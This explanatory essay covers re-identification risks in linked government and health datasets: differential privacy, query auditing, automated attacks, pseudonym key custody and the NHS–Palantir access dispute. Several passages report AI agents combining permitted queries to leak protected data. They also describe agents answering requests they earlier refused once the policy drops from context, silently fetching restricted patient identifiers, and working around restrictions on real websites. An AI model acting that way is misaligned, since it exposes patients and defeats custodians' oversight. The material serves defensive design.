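The easiest mistake to make with a linked dataset is to set ε per record instead of per person. If a hospital system uses ε = 1 per visit, the guarantee for a patient with 20 visits weakens to ε = 20 for her whole history. Joining tax and benefit records adds more rows about her and weakens it further. The custodian should set ε per person across all the agencies, which usually means capping how many rows each person can contribute. With a cap of ten visits, a count of visits needs ten times as much noise as it would under per-visit protection, and it omits some visits by the sickest patients.

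Software for differential privacy can leak data even when the mathematics behind it is correct. In 2012 Ilya Mironov, then a researcher at Microsoft, showed that common software for generating Laplace noise could leak the true answer. Computers store decimals with limited precision, so some noisy results were possible with one true count and impossible with another. The last few digits of an answer could therefore reveal what the noise was meant to hide. Programmers can avoid this by using noise that takes only whole-number values, as the Census Bureau did. Near and Darais compare writing this software to writing cryptography and advise using existing libraries.

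Other releases can also undermine the guarantee. If the benefits office publishes exact monthly totals from its own records, the privacy budget doesn't account for them, and an attacker can combine them with the noisy ones. The guarantee also doesn't protect stored data. As the draft guidance notes, a leak of the raw records nullifies it completely.

Having a language model describe groups of records in general terms, without differential privacy, can still expose individuals. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this approach on a local copy of Clio, Anthropic's system for summarizing how people use its chatbot. Clio removes personal details, groups similar chats, drops small groups and has a model check each summary for leaks. The attackers could add chats and knew a target's age, gender and one symptom. They recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the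 invented medical chats they targeted, and were almost never wrong when they were confident. Anthropic said that an outside audit had failed to re-identify any users, but the researchers replied that the audit hadn't considered an attacker who could plant chats. Planting records in a government dataset would probably be harder, though anyone who can submit a form with a free-text box can add some text.

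### What the theorem leaves out

Differential privacy still lets people learn true facts about groups. If 90% of the 2,000 people who worked at a certain factory have lung disease, a noisy count will show it, and an agent that finds a former worker's employment history online can infer that he is probably ill. The agent could make the same inference if his record weren't in the dataset. Differential privacy permits this because researchers want this kind of finding, but the worker may not feel that his privacy was protected.

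Statistics are also less accurate for small groups. Noise of 5 barely affects a count of 4,000 diabetes patients, but it can change a count of six patients with another disease to one or eleven. Howarth adds that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise. If officials use these counts to allocate money, the errors will most affect the people the noise protects.

Noisy statistics don't help with contacting patients who are overdue for a scan or investigating a suspicious claim. At ε = 1, a yes-or-no answer about whether one named patient is overdue can be right at most 73% of the time, because differential privacy limits how much any answer can depend on one person's record. For these tasks, the custodian has to give someone access to individual records.

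## Checking and refusing queries

Noise protects people by making every answer slightly wrong. A custodian who needs exact answers can instead use query auditing, which means looking for queries that expose someone, alone or in combination. Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* distinguish online auditing, in which software decides whether to answer each query as it arrives, from offline auditing, in which someone examines the queries and answers afterward. Only an online check can prevent a disclosure, but an offline check can take account of what other users asked later.

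### Minimum group sizes

The simplest online check refuses any query that covers fewer than, say, ten people. It blocks a direct question about the only vet in Northmoor but not the differencing attack on her. *QuerySnout* (Creţu, Cully and Houssiau, 2022) says researchers have known about this weakness since at least 1979.

If a custodian refuses any query whose group differs from an earlier one by fewer than ten people, three counts are enough to get around the rule. The first covers the vet, 40 teachers and 60 drivers, the second only the teachers, and the third only the drivers. Any two of these groups differ by at least 41 people, so the rule allows all three counts, yet subtracting the second and third from the first gives the vet's diagnosis.

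Checking group size also fails to protect people when everyone in a group has the same illness, or when the attacker already knows about most of its members. If she knows the diagnoses of nine people in a group of ten, a count for the whole group reveals the tenth person's diagnosis.

### Why combinations are hard to check

To catch every combination, the system has to work out whether a new answer, combined with all the earlier ones, would reveal anyone's value. Shmatikov gives a small puzzle that shows the difficulty. Suppose a system has reported that exactly one person claimed a benefit among Ann, Ben and Dev, exactly one among Ben and Cara, and exactly one among Ann and Cara. The last two counts mean that Ann and Ben either both claimed or both didn't, and that Cara did the opposite. If Ann and Ben had both claimed, the first count would be at least two. So neither did, which means Cara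 and Dev did, and the three counts have exposed all four people.

If the secret values were amounts of money, the same three totals would fit endless combinations and expose nobody. Software can check such totals quickly with linear algebra. For yes-or-no values, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved in 2000 that the same check is coNP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every set of queries, and finding one would prove that P equals NP, which most experts doubt. Trying every possibility is impractical, because 100 people have about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations of yes and no. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) identified which other kinds of statistical query can be checked quickly and showed that the rest are just as hard, assuming a conjecture about related problems.

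These results concern the worst case, and many real cases are easier. For example, the Census Bureau's researchers showed that for 70% of blocks, only one set of records fits the published tables. A custodian could use similar software on small groups.

Another fast but cautious test checks whether every person has a counterpart with the opposite claim status who has appeared in exactly the same queries. If so, nobody is exposed, because swapping the two people's values would leave every answer unchanged. A system using this test would refuse some harmless queries. Its refusals would also depend on who actually claimed, which creates another problem.

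### When a refusal gives the answer away

An attacker asks for the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Cara. The system answers £90,000, which doesn't show who earns it. The attacker then asks for the highest salary among Ann and Ben. If the true answer is lower, the attacker could work out that Cara earns £90,000, so the system refuses. If the true answer is £90,000, giving it doesn't expose anyone, so the system answers. An attacker who knows these rules can infer from a refusal that Cara earns £90,000, which the refusal was supposed to hide.

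A minimum group size of ten doesn't prevent this. The attacker can ask for the highest salary in a group of eleven and then leave out one person at a time. The system answers until she leaves out the top earner, so she can tell from the refusal whose salary it is. If nobody ties for the top salary, she learns one person's exact salary per group, or about 9,000 salaries on a payroll of 100,000. This takes seven queries per group on average, so an agent sending one query a second would finish in less than 18 hours.

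A single refusal can expose several people. In an example Shmatikov credits to Nissim, a system reports that three values total £150,000, then refuses to give the highest. The highest value would expose someone only if all three were equal, so the refusal reveals that each is £50,000.

One fix is to work out everything a refusal reveals and take it into account when checking later queries. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes a system that does this for sums, maximums, minimums and several other statistics.

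### Deciding without the true answer

In 2005 Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed simulatable auditing. The system decides whether to answer a new query using only that query and the earlier queries and answers, without looking at the new query's true answer. The attacker has the same information and could predict the decision herself, so she learns nothing new from a refusal.

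After releasing the £90,000 figure, such a system checks whether any salaries consistent with it would make the next answer revealing. The answer would be revealing if Cara were the top earner, so the system refuses the query about Ann and Ben no matter who earns the most. If all three are equally likely to be the top earner, two out of three such refusals withhold a harmless answer. With groups of eleven, the proportion rises to ten out of eleven.

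The strict version is useless for counts because it has to refuse all of them. For example, the answer to "How many of these 40 people have epilepsy?" could be 40, which would reveal everyone's diagnosis. The system could avoid most of these refusals by checking the true count first, but then its refusals would leak information again.

Kenthapadi and colleagues also proposed a looser standard, which allows an answer if it barely changes the odds that someone's value lies in any small range. The custodian has to assume what the attacker already believes about the values, and an agent may have found more online than the custodian assumed. Differential privacy doesn't depend on this assumption, and government tables are mostly counts, so adding noise is usually more practical than strict refusal.

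### Automated attacks on noisy systems

Some systems combine refusals with noise but don't limit the total privacy loss. Diffix is the most heavily studied. It suppresses counts below a threshold that varies randomly around four, adds noise for each condition in a query, and rounds the result (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024, *QueryCheetah*). It gives the same answer to a repeated query, so repetition doesn't average the noise away. Its developers ran two bounty programs that paid experts to attack it. Researchers found four weaknesses manually or with partial automation. The developers added defenses, and researchers then found new weaknesses.

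Designing an attack like this can take experts months. Creţu and colleagues automated the process with QuerySnout, a program that searches for a useful set of queries and learns to infer one secret value from the answers. They tested it on Diffix, on a generic noisy system, and on TableBuilder, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics uses to share census data. QuerySnout matched or beat the best attacks that experts had designed. Against a simple differentially private system with ε set to 5 or 10, it was nearly as accurate as any attack could be.

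The tests favored the attacker, who knew every detail in the target's record except the secret one. Nobody else in the data had the same details, and in one of the two scenarios she also knew everyone else's complete record. But the tests were realistic in that she could practice on her own copy of the software. The real system would then log only the finished attack, which might take a few hundred queries.

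QueryCheetah, a later program, is 18 times faster, which makes it practical to test many targets and a wider range of queries. It found ways around the defenses that Diffix's developers had added after earlier attacks. A custodian can't list and block every dangerous combination of queries, because even a restricted query language allows about 10<sup>131</sup> possible sets of 100 queries.

The latest version of Diffix forbids queries with conditions, such as "people in Northmoor". All the known attacks rely on conditions, but most analysis does too. A custodian who wants to allow conditions should run programs like these on the system before opening it to users. Both research teams have published their code, so attackers can use it too.

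### Agents that combine harmless answers

An attacker can also have the custodian's own AI agent plan the queries. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-source data-analysis agents and two commercial services, Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent, on business databases. In some tests, the attacker asked a series of permitted questions whose answers together disclosed protected data. In others, the attacker gave the agent one broad task, and the agent chose the permitted queries and combined the results.

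| System | Attacker asks step by step | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source agents | 8–44% succeeded | 20–40% succeeded |
| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks | 0% | 4% |

Each system faced only 25 attempts of each kind, so Databricks' true rate could be as high as 11%, even though the measured rate was 0%. The researchers also counted any unauthorized effect as a success, so a success didn't always expose a whole record.

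These attacks exploited policies that approved each query separately and didn't track what a session had disclosed in total. The results therefore show what can happen without query auditing, but not how well auditing would work. Changing the language model made the attacks succeed less often but didn't stop them. In one open-source agent, the step-by-step attacks succeeded 44% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 16% to 32% with three other models.

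Relying on the model to refuse is also risky. In a long session, query results can push the privacy policy out of the agent's working memory, and the agent may then answer a request it refused earlier. Attacks of this kind succeeded in up to 64% of attempts on the open-source agents and 24% on BigQuery, but never on Databricks. The custodian should therefore put the check in separate software between the agent and the database.

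That software could use a model trained for the task. In *SAFENLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed rules miss attacks that depend on inference and wrongly flag many harmless queries. They trained a language model to judge each question together with the earlier ones. It does this before the database produces the new answer, so its refusals can't reveal that answer. The model outperformed larger general-purpose models in their tests, but unlike a simulatable auditor, it comes with no proof of privacy, and an attacker could search for sequences of questions that it misses.

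### Monthly reviews and an agent's pace

Many custodians also review logs after the fact. NHS England says a team audits logs of each user's access and activity in its identifiable data store every month. A monthly review may be reasonable for a small group of human users, but an agent can do much more than a person between reviews. At 17 minutes per target, the average in the Swiss location study, one agent could try to re-identify about 2,500 people in a month.

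| Time between reviews | Attempts by one agent | Attempts by 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2,500 | 254,000 |
| 7 days | 590 | 59,000 |
| 1 day | 85 | 8,500 |
| 1 hour | 3 or 4 | 350 |

This is a calculation of what an agent could do, and there is no evidence that anyone has done it at NHS England. Attacks that use only queries could be much faster. At one query a second, 300 queries take five minutes, so even an hourly review would usually come too late. A limit of 100 queries a day would make the same attack take three days and give a daily review a chance to interrupt it. It would also hinder an analyst with good reasons to have an agent run 1,000 queries.

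A late review is still useful because the custodian can withdraw access, and identify and warn the people whose data leaked. People may also behave better if they know that someone reads the logs, since they could lose their jobs, but an agent doesn't have that reason to behave well.

### Split attacks and false alarms

Two people can split the two queries of a differencing attack between them, and a check that considers each user separately will allow both. To prevent this, the system has to treat all users as if they were one person. It may then refuse an honest analyst's query because of what others have asked. For example, a planner might get a refusal because a researcher in another city asked something similar last year.

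An attacker can also repeat the same query after the data change. If the number of people with epilepsy in a village rises from 36 to 37 in a month when only one person moved in, a neighbor can guess that the newcomer has epilepsy. The check therefore has to cover past versions of the dataset as well as past queries.

Wang and colleagues point out that many data agents connect to the database through one shared account, so the database can't distinguish between users. The custodian should require each agent to pass on the identity of the person it works for.

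*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, concludes that the two least-protected risks are leaks from combined queries and from inference across sessions. Of the safeguards it reviews, only information-flow control covers both. This method labels each piece of data and keeps the label when an agent combines that data with something else. A rule can then block, for example, any result that draws on both diagnoses and employers. But the labels work only inside the system, so two users could still compare their answers over the phone.

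Software can monitor the log continuously and alert a reviewer, but most of its alerts may be false. Suppose a system handles 100,000 sessions a month, ten of which are attacks. If the software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate sessions, it will produce nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Spending ten minutes on each alert would take one person about 168 hours, or a month of full-time work. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make the workload manageable, but the software would probably miss more attacks. Agents add to the problem because one doing legitimate work may run hundreds of nearly identical queries, just as an attacker would.

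### Records that agents read but don't mention

An agent may read a record without mentioning it, so a log of its answers isn't enough to show what it read. Wen and Li saw this with names in web search results. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, measured it with the medical records of 100 invented patients, in 374,000 trials of five language models. The agents could call one tool for clinical facts, another for laboratory results, and a restricted one for names, addresses and other identifiers. Five of the nine tasks, such as checking for drug interactions, needed no identifiers.

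Claude Opus 4.8 never used the restricted tool for those five tasks. GPT-5.5 used it in 0.5% of trials without a privacy policy and in none with one, but in 21% when the instructions told it to use every tool. The other three models used it in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials even under the strictest policy. In roughly half to nine-tenths of the trials where they used it, depending on the model, the answer contained none of the identifiers, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed the tool use.

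The three models fetched identifiers 43% to 76% of the time when the user claimed, without evidence, that someone had approved every tool, compared with about 1% for a plain request. These rates cover trials both with and without a policy. The answers weren't clearly better when the models had read the identifiers.

Lee and colleagues then tested a separate check that had to approve each use of the restricted tool. They applied it to calls that one of the models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had proposed under the strictest policy. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the checking, it blocked every unnecessary call and 0.6% of the necessary ones. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no mistakes, but it used the researchers' own labels of which tasks needed identifiers. Real requests would be harder to sort. The test also left out free-text notes, where names and clinical facts appear together.

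The researchers recommend logging every tool call with its purpose and task. A reviewer can then ask why an agent opened an address when its task was to check a drug interaction, even if the address never appeared in its answer.

### Sending code to the data

Another design keeps the rows away from both analysts and their agents. OpenSAFELY, which Stevanoski and colleagues list among the query systems that governments use, applies this design to let researchers analyze English family doctors' records. A researcher writes the analysis code and tests it on dummy data. OpenSAFELY then runs the code on the real pseudonymized records inside a secure environment, and trained staff check the resulting tables and charts before releasing them. A public log shows which project ran which code and when.

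This design suits AI agents because they can write and correct the code using only dummy data. An agent therefore never has a patient's record in its working memory, so it can't silently read an identifier or type a diagnosis into a search engine.

The results could still expose someone. The code might put one patient's details in a table, or two projects might release totals that differ by one person. A checker can find the patient's details by reading the table, but has to know what other projects have released to notice that the totals differ by one person. Checking is also slow. If each result takes half an hour, one person can check 16 in an eight-hour day, while an agent could submit hundreds. The delay offers some protection, because an attack that needs 300 results would take one checker almost four weeks.

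The public log lets outsiders notice a suspicious study that the custodian missed. But it also shows attackers what other people have asked, and published papers may supply the answers. The design also doesn't suit every task. A researcher can't check a strange row for errors, and nobody can use a table of totals to contact a patient.

### What a log can prove

A complete log shows which account ran a query, when, and what the system returned. If the custodian has kept the answers, it can also test whether those answers were enough to determine a particular person's diagnosis. Checking this for one person is often practical, though checking it for everyone may not be.

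A log can't prove that nobody re-identified anyone, because the attacker may take the last step on another computer, using a news story or a former colleague's memory. An account name also doesn't prove who was using the account, or whether a person or an agent chose the query.

A month without alerts may mean that nobody attacked or that the reviewers missed an attack. The custodian can estimate how often reviewers miss attacks by planting some. A tester runs known attack patterns against invented people, from several accounts and without warning the reviewers, and the custodian records how many attacks they catch and how long it takes. Even if the reviewers catch all 20 planted attacks, they could still be missing up to 14% of similar ones. The tester should also include new patterns found by programs such as QueryCheetah, because reviewers who catch every familiar attack may still miss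 new ones.

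## Deciding who may restore names

Anyone who can get names restored on request can re-identify people without clever queries or outside data. Some requests are legitimate, so the custodian has to decide who holds the key, whether a second body must agree, what reason a requester must give, how many records one requester may restore, and when the permission expires.

### Who holds the key

If the analysts' own team holds the key or look-up table, pseudonymization prevents accidental disclosure but little else. If another team in the same organization holds it, an analyst must at least ask that team to restore a name. But both teams report to the same chief executive, who can order the key holder to cooperate. A separate organization is in a better position to refuse, unless the data custodian controls its budget or appoints its head.

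A custodian can also split the key so that nobody holds all of it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The custodian picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It then gives three officials one point each: y = 10 at x = 1, y = 13 at x = 2, and y = 16 at x = 3. Any two officials can recover the key by drawing the line through their points, which crosses x = 0 at 7. One official alone can't recover it, because lines through a single point can cross x = 0 anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and remainder arithmetic, so a single point reveals nothing about the key.

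Once two officials combine their shares, however, they have the whole key and can restore every name in the dataset. Splitting is therefore better for a backup key than for daily requests about single patients. For daily requests, two bodies can encrypt the identifier in turn. A health agency encrypts the NHS number, and an independent body encrypts the resulting code with its own key. To restore one name, the independent body decrypts the code first, and the health agency then decrypts the result. Each body sees every request, keeps its own log and can refuse, and neither ever holds both keys.

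Requiring two approvals helps only if the approvers judge separately. If each wrongly accepts 10% of improper requests and their mistakes are independent, 1% get through. If the second approver signs whatever the first has signed, 10% still get through. Requiring two approvals also blocks more proper requests. If each approver independently rejects 5% of them, almost 10% fail. An emergency department can't wait for either approver, so the custodian needs an exception that restores a single record immediately and alerts a reviewer afterward.

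### Reasons, limits and expiry dates

Requiring a written reason makes people think and creates evidence against anyone who lies. But an agent can write a thousand plausible reasons in minutes, so the approver should check each one against a record that the requester can't edit. If the stated reason is that patient 7QX is overdue for a scan, software can confirm this in the appointments system before anyone sees a name.

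The right daily limit depends on the work. A clinic that phones 30 overdue patients a day might need to restore 40 names a day, but not 4,000. The custodian should also cap the total, because an agent that restores 40 names a day will have 3,600 after 90 days without exceeding the daily limit.

An employee may need access to names for months, but an agent needs it only until its task ends, perhaps after 20 minutes. By the time access expires, the agent may have copied names into a spreadsheet, its notes or a log, so the custodian has to set deletion dates for those copies too.

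### Cipher, a commercial design

Cipher, an encryption tool in Palantir's data platform Foundry, offers several of these controls. It serves here only as an example of a design, because NHS England's assessments name a different tool, IQVIA's NHS-PET, as the one that masks national data.

Palantir's *Example Cipher use case* describes the intended arrangement, in which an administrator encrypts the sensitive columns by default and staff with a legitimate purpose decrypt individual fields when they need them. The system keeps an audit trail. Users never handle the key, because they act through a license that permits particular operations. Palantir's *Getting started* lists three kinds of license.

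| License | What the holder may decrypt | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Operational User | Individual values, such as one patient's name | Optional rate limit, and a log of every value |
| Data Manager | Whole columns, with point-and-click tools | Permission to encrypt, decrypt or both |
| Admin | Whole columns, with code | As above, but the holder effectively gets the key |

With a limit of 50 values a day, someone with an Operational User License would need about 55 years to decrypt a million names. Someone with a Data Manager License that permits decryption could do it in one job. The limit therefore gives no protection if the same person or agent holds both licenses. It counts values, not people, so restoring one patient's name, address and phone number uses three of the 50.

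Permission to encrypt can also expose identities, as with any masking service. If the custodian has chosen Cipher's deterministic option, which Palantir recommends for joining tables, a user who can't decrypt anything could still encrypt a neighbor's name to find that person's code. A rate limit doesn't prevent this, because one attempt is enough.

A custodian grants a decryption license by letting a user view it, as with sharing a file. Palantir's example puts the license in the same project as the masked data, where operational staff work. This is convenient, but a custodian who adds an agent to the project should check whether the agent also gets the license.

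### When an agent holds the license

Foundry can show a checkpoint, a prompt that asks the user to justify a sensitive action before continuing. Some decryption happens where no prompt can appear, such as in Functions (programs that run inside Foundry) or when other software calls Cipher directly. The custodian can let an Operational User License bypass checkpoints in these cases. According to Palantir, the system still logs each value and applies the rate limit.

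Letting automated calls bypass checkpoints is sensible for a program that prints appointment letters, because someone has reviewed the code and it decrypts names for the same reason every time. An agent also usually works through automated calls, but it decides which values to decrypt as it goes. If its license bypasses checkpoints, nobody has to state why it wants a name. The log will record that it decrypted 40 names, but not whether its task required them. The rate limit is then the main control that can stop the agent partway through, and the custodian may not have set one.

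Keeping the prompt doesn't guarantee that a person will answer it, because an agent that can operate a browser can also type in a reason. Agents may also get around a restriction without anyone asking them to. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and the incidents didn't involve a decryption tool, but they are still a good reason not to rely on a restriction that an agent can bypass.

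Giving the agent only codes is safer. For example, it can find 40 overdue patients and pass their codes to a clerk, who restores the names and sends the letters. A letter-printing program could do the same job, as long as it doesn't return the names to the agent. If an agent has to see names, it should have its own license that has a low limit and expires when the task ends. A person can approve each batch with a physical security key, which the agent can't press. The agent shouldn't borrow an employee's license, because its actions would then be logged as the employee's.

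### Who could see names in the NHS intake area

NHS England's written rules for the platform's intake area, where it prepares identifiable records before masking them, appeared strict. Its July 2025 assessment said that "Only NHSE Staff with genuine need" would be allowed to see identifiable data. One official approved access, relying on an assistant director to verify that each person's role required it. Applicants also needed a criminal-record check and training on patient opt-outs, and had to work in the UK. The software blocked downloads by default.

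These checks involved two officials but only one organization. NHS England also hadn't yet documented how it would remove people's access when they changed jobs. It set a November 2025 deadline for this, although it already rated the remaining risk as low.

The assessment was wrong about who had access. NHS England said in its later response that three Palantir engineers had administrator access so that they could provide technical support at all hours. As of June 15, 2026, another 33 engineers from various suppliers had more limited access to particular datasets, for tasks such as writing code and checking new products. Engineers in the intake area could open identifiable records, though NHS England said they didn't do so routinely.

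The documents were inconsistent about what data Palantir processed. The assessment named Palantir as a company that processes personal data in the intake area, which might have led a careful reader to ask what its staff could see. But NHS England's January 2026 privacy notice said that Palantir processed "de-identified data".

The public learned of the access from a leaked briefing that an NHS data official wrote in April 2026. Digital Health News' *Palantir to be granted ‘unlimited access’ to NHS patient data* (2026) describes the Financial Times' report on it. Previously, people working in the intake area had to apply for access to each identifiable dataset. The official wrote that NHS England would create an "admin" role with "unlimited access" to the area, and that outside workers had asked for the same permissions because separate applications were "too inconvenient". The official warned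 that this could damage public confidence, and recommended a cap on the number of outside administrators, time limits and regular reviews. NHS England reportedly accepted these recommendations, according to Think Digital Partners' *NHS England expands external access to patient data platform amid transparency concerns* (2026).

Louis Mosley, executive vice chair of Palantir UK, replied that "unlimited" described a technical permission in one staging environment, not access to all NHS patient data, as Digital Health News' *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026) reports. He was right about the scope, but that environment is where national records still have names attached.

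On May 15, NHS England told an advisory group that the assessment contained an error, according to the minutes (*Data Transformation Check and Challenge Group*, 2026). Two weeks later, in a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Preet Kaur Gill said that supplier access was "not a new development" and that the published assessments had consistently governed it. The second claim is hard to accept, because the published assessment for the intake area described access for NHS staff only. Either the access was long-standing and the assessment was wrong from the start, or the April briefing described a real change and nobody updated the assessment.

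The National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, is an independent official who advises on the use of health data. Her office had reviewed the assessment. In a statement on June 3, she said the office had not known that contractors could see identifiable data and had asked NHS England to explain.

MPs questioned Gill on June 16. According to the UK Parliament's transcript, she apologized but said that correcting the document "did not change who has access to the data". One MP asked who audited that access. Ayub Bhayat, an NHS England official, confirmed that NHS England audits itself through a separate team.

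NHS England apologized for the error and promised to correct the assessment, but defended the access. It argued that large public systems commonly rely on specialist suppliers, and that these engineers act only on its instructions. It also said it was looking for safe ways to reduce supplier access. Outside administrators need security clearance and senior approval, and NHS England must recheck every three months that they still need access. The monthly log review covers them too. The corrected assessment was still awaiting approval on June 19, according to NHS England's minutes.

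In July, Byrne updated her statement. NHS England had told her that the access was technically necessary, but she said her office was "not in a position to independently verify" this (National Data Guardian, 2026). Her office isn't a regulator and can't investigate or enforce anything. She still supported the platform's aims, but said that public confidence erodes quickly when people are surprised by who can see their data and why.

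The defense is partly convincing. Someone has to be able to repair a national system at any hour, and three administrators is a small number. But fixing a fault doesn't always require reading patients' records. NHS England could block administrators' access to records by default and unlock a dataset for a few hours when a fault requires it. Whether this would work in the intake area is unclear from outside, so an independent technical review would be useful.

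The case also shows that having a separate company mask the data can keep names out of the analysts' instance, but can't hide them from the Palantir staff who administer the intake area before it.

Three Palantir engineers still had administrator access in August, according to a letter from James Frith, Gill's successor. The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* reports that Frith also wrote that opt-outs from data sharing had recently risen by about 60,000 in four months. He attributed the rise to media interest and was worried about mistrust of Palantir. But according to NHS England's minutes, opting out doesn't remove a patient's data from the platform. It stops other uses of the data, such as research, but doesn't change what an administrator can see.

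Palantir's contract runs until March 2029, but *WIN* (Good Law Project, 2026) reports that the transition to a replacement begins in January. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new tender will start in late 2027. Any replacement will also need administrators, so the tender is a good opportunity to specify when they may see names and who outside NHS England will check that they comply.

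### When the custodian wants the names

All these controls depend on the custodian wanting to keep names hidden. In April 2026 the minister Zubir Ahmed was asked in a parliamentary question what would prevent data on the NHS platform from being used for immigration enforcement, now or in the future. He answered that the data remained under the NHS's "full control" and that the supplier, Palantir, couldn't use them for its own purposes. This restrains Palantir but wouldn't stop a later government from changing what the NHS may do with the data.

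US federal agencies have been combining named records on a large scale since 2025. Schwartz and Trujillo (2026), in *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, describe three waves. The first involved the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump created. In the second, agencies shared data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In the third, the government tried to use combined data to remove people from state voter rolls.

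The government has given several reasons for combining records. A March 2025 executive order told agencies to eliminate "information silos" in order to find waste, fraud and abuse. Sharing tax data with ICE was meant to support immigration enforcement. Another order that month told agencies to help states check voters' citizenship, on the grounds that the country had not adequately enforced its election rules. Some of these aims require linked data. For example, a benefits office has to compare its records with death records to tell whether it is paying someone who has died.

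Schwartz and Trujillo, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, call the consolidation unlawful. They argue that it leads to mistakes and abuse and discourages people from taking part in society. They also note that Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974 after officials had compiled lists of enemies and spied on activists and federal employees. The act generally forbids an agency to disclose a person's record without consent, even to another agency. One exception allows disclosure for a "routine use," meaning a purpose compatible with the reason the agency collected the record, so many disputes are about how broadly an agency can define that purpose.

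Courts have ruled differently on access to government records. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed DOGE staff to use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, later upheld a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocks mass sharing of tax data with ICE while that case continues, according to Public Citizen's *Court Blocks IRS from Handing Private Taxpayer Information En Masse to ICE*.

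The clearest ruling concerns SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security system for checking immigration status that the government had expanded to check voters. The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights group, sued with its Louisiana and Virginia branches, and Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the expanded database on June 22, 2026. Xinhua's *U.S. judge blocks Trump administration's database of Americans' private information* (2026) quotes her finding that agencies had "haphazardly combined and repurposed" millions of Americans' information, including citizenship data they knew was unreliable. States had used the database to remove eligible citizens from their voter rolls.

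An appeals court then refused to suspend the ruling, so the government couldn't use the system for mass removals before the midterm elections, according to EPIC's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump Administration Effort to Reinstate SAVE Voter Purge Database*. This refusal didn't decide whether the ruling was correct.

Pseudonyms wouldn't have prevented the voter removals or the sharing of tax data with ICE, because both programs required people's names. To remove a voter listed as 7QX, for example, a state would have to find out who that person is.

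### What can restrain the owner of a mask

Pseudonymization still offers some protection when the data's owner can reverse it, because it stops curious employees from browsing names and makes a stolen file less useful. If a separate body holds the key, its log also records each name the owner asked for. But the owner may be able to replace a reluctant key holder, rewrite the list of acceptable reasons, or raise the limit from 40 names to 40 million.

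Destroying the key doesn't prevent the custodian from restoring names if the agencies keep their original records. The custodian could match masked rows to the named originals by comparing dates, diagnoses and payments. This is the same attack an outsider would use, but with nearly perfect auxiliary data. To give up the ability to restore names, a custodian has to delete the linked rows or avoid keeping them in one place.

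Under separate custody, each agency keeps its own records, and an independent body links only the columns that an approved project needs, then deletes the result when the project ends. A government that wanted a permanent file on everyone would then need the cooperation of several organizations, any of which could refuse or alert the public. To be independent in practice, the linking body needs a legal right to refuse, a protected budget and a head whom ministers can't easily dismiss.

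The law can forbid a use of data no matter who holds the key, and a court can order the government to undo what it has built. In the SAVE case, the League said that the judge had ordered the government to "end and disentangle" the database. But courts are slow, and the ruling came in June 2026, after an executive order in March 2025 and a lawsuit that September. By then, states had already removed citizens from their voter rolls.

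Someone also has to discover a violation before they can sue. In the NHS case, a leak made the access public. Sending an outside auditor a copy of every request to restore names as it is made would reveal misuse sooner, as long as administrators couldn't see names any other way.

A legislature can permit a use it once banned, and if a linked dataset already exists, officials can immediately use it for that purpose. For especially sensitive combinations, such as health and immigration records, it is therefore safer not to keep a permanent linked copy, even a masked one.
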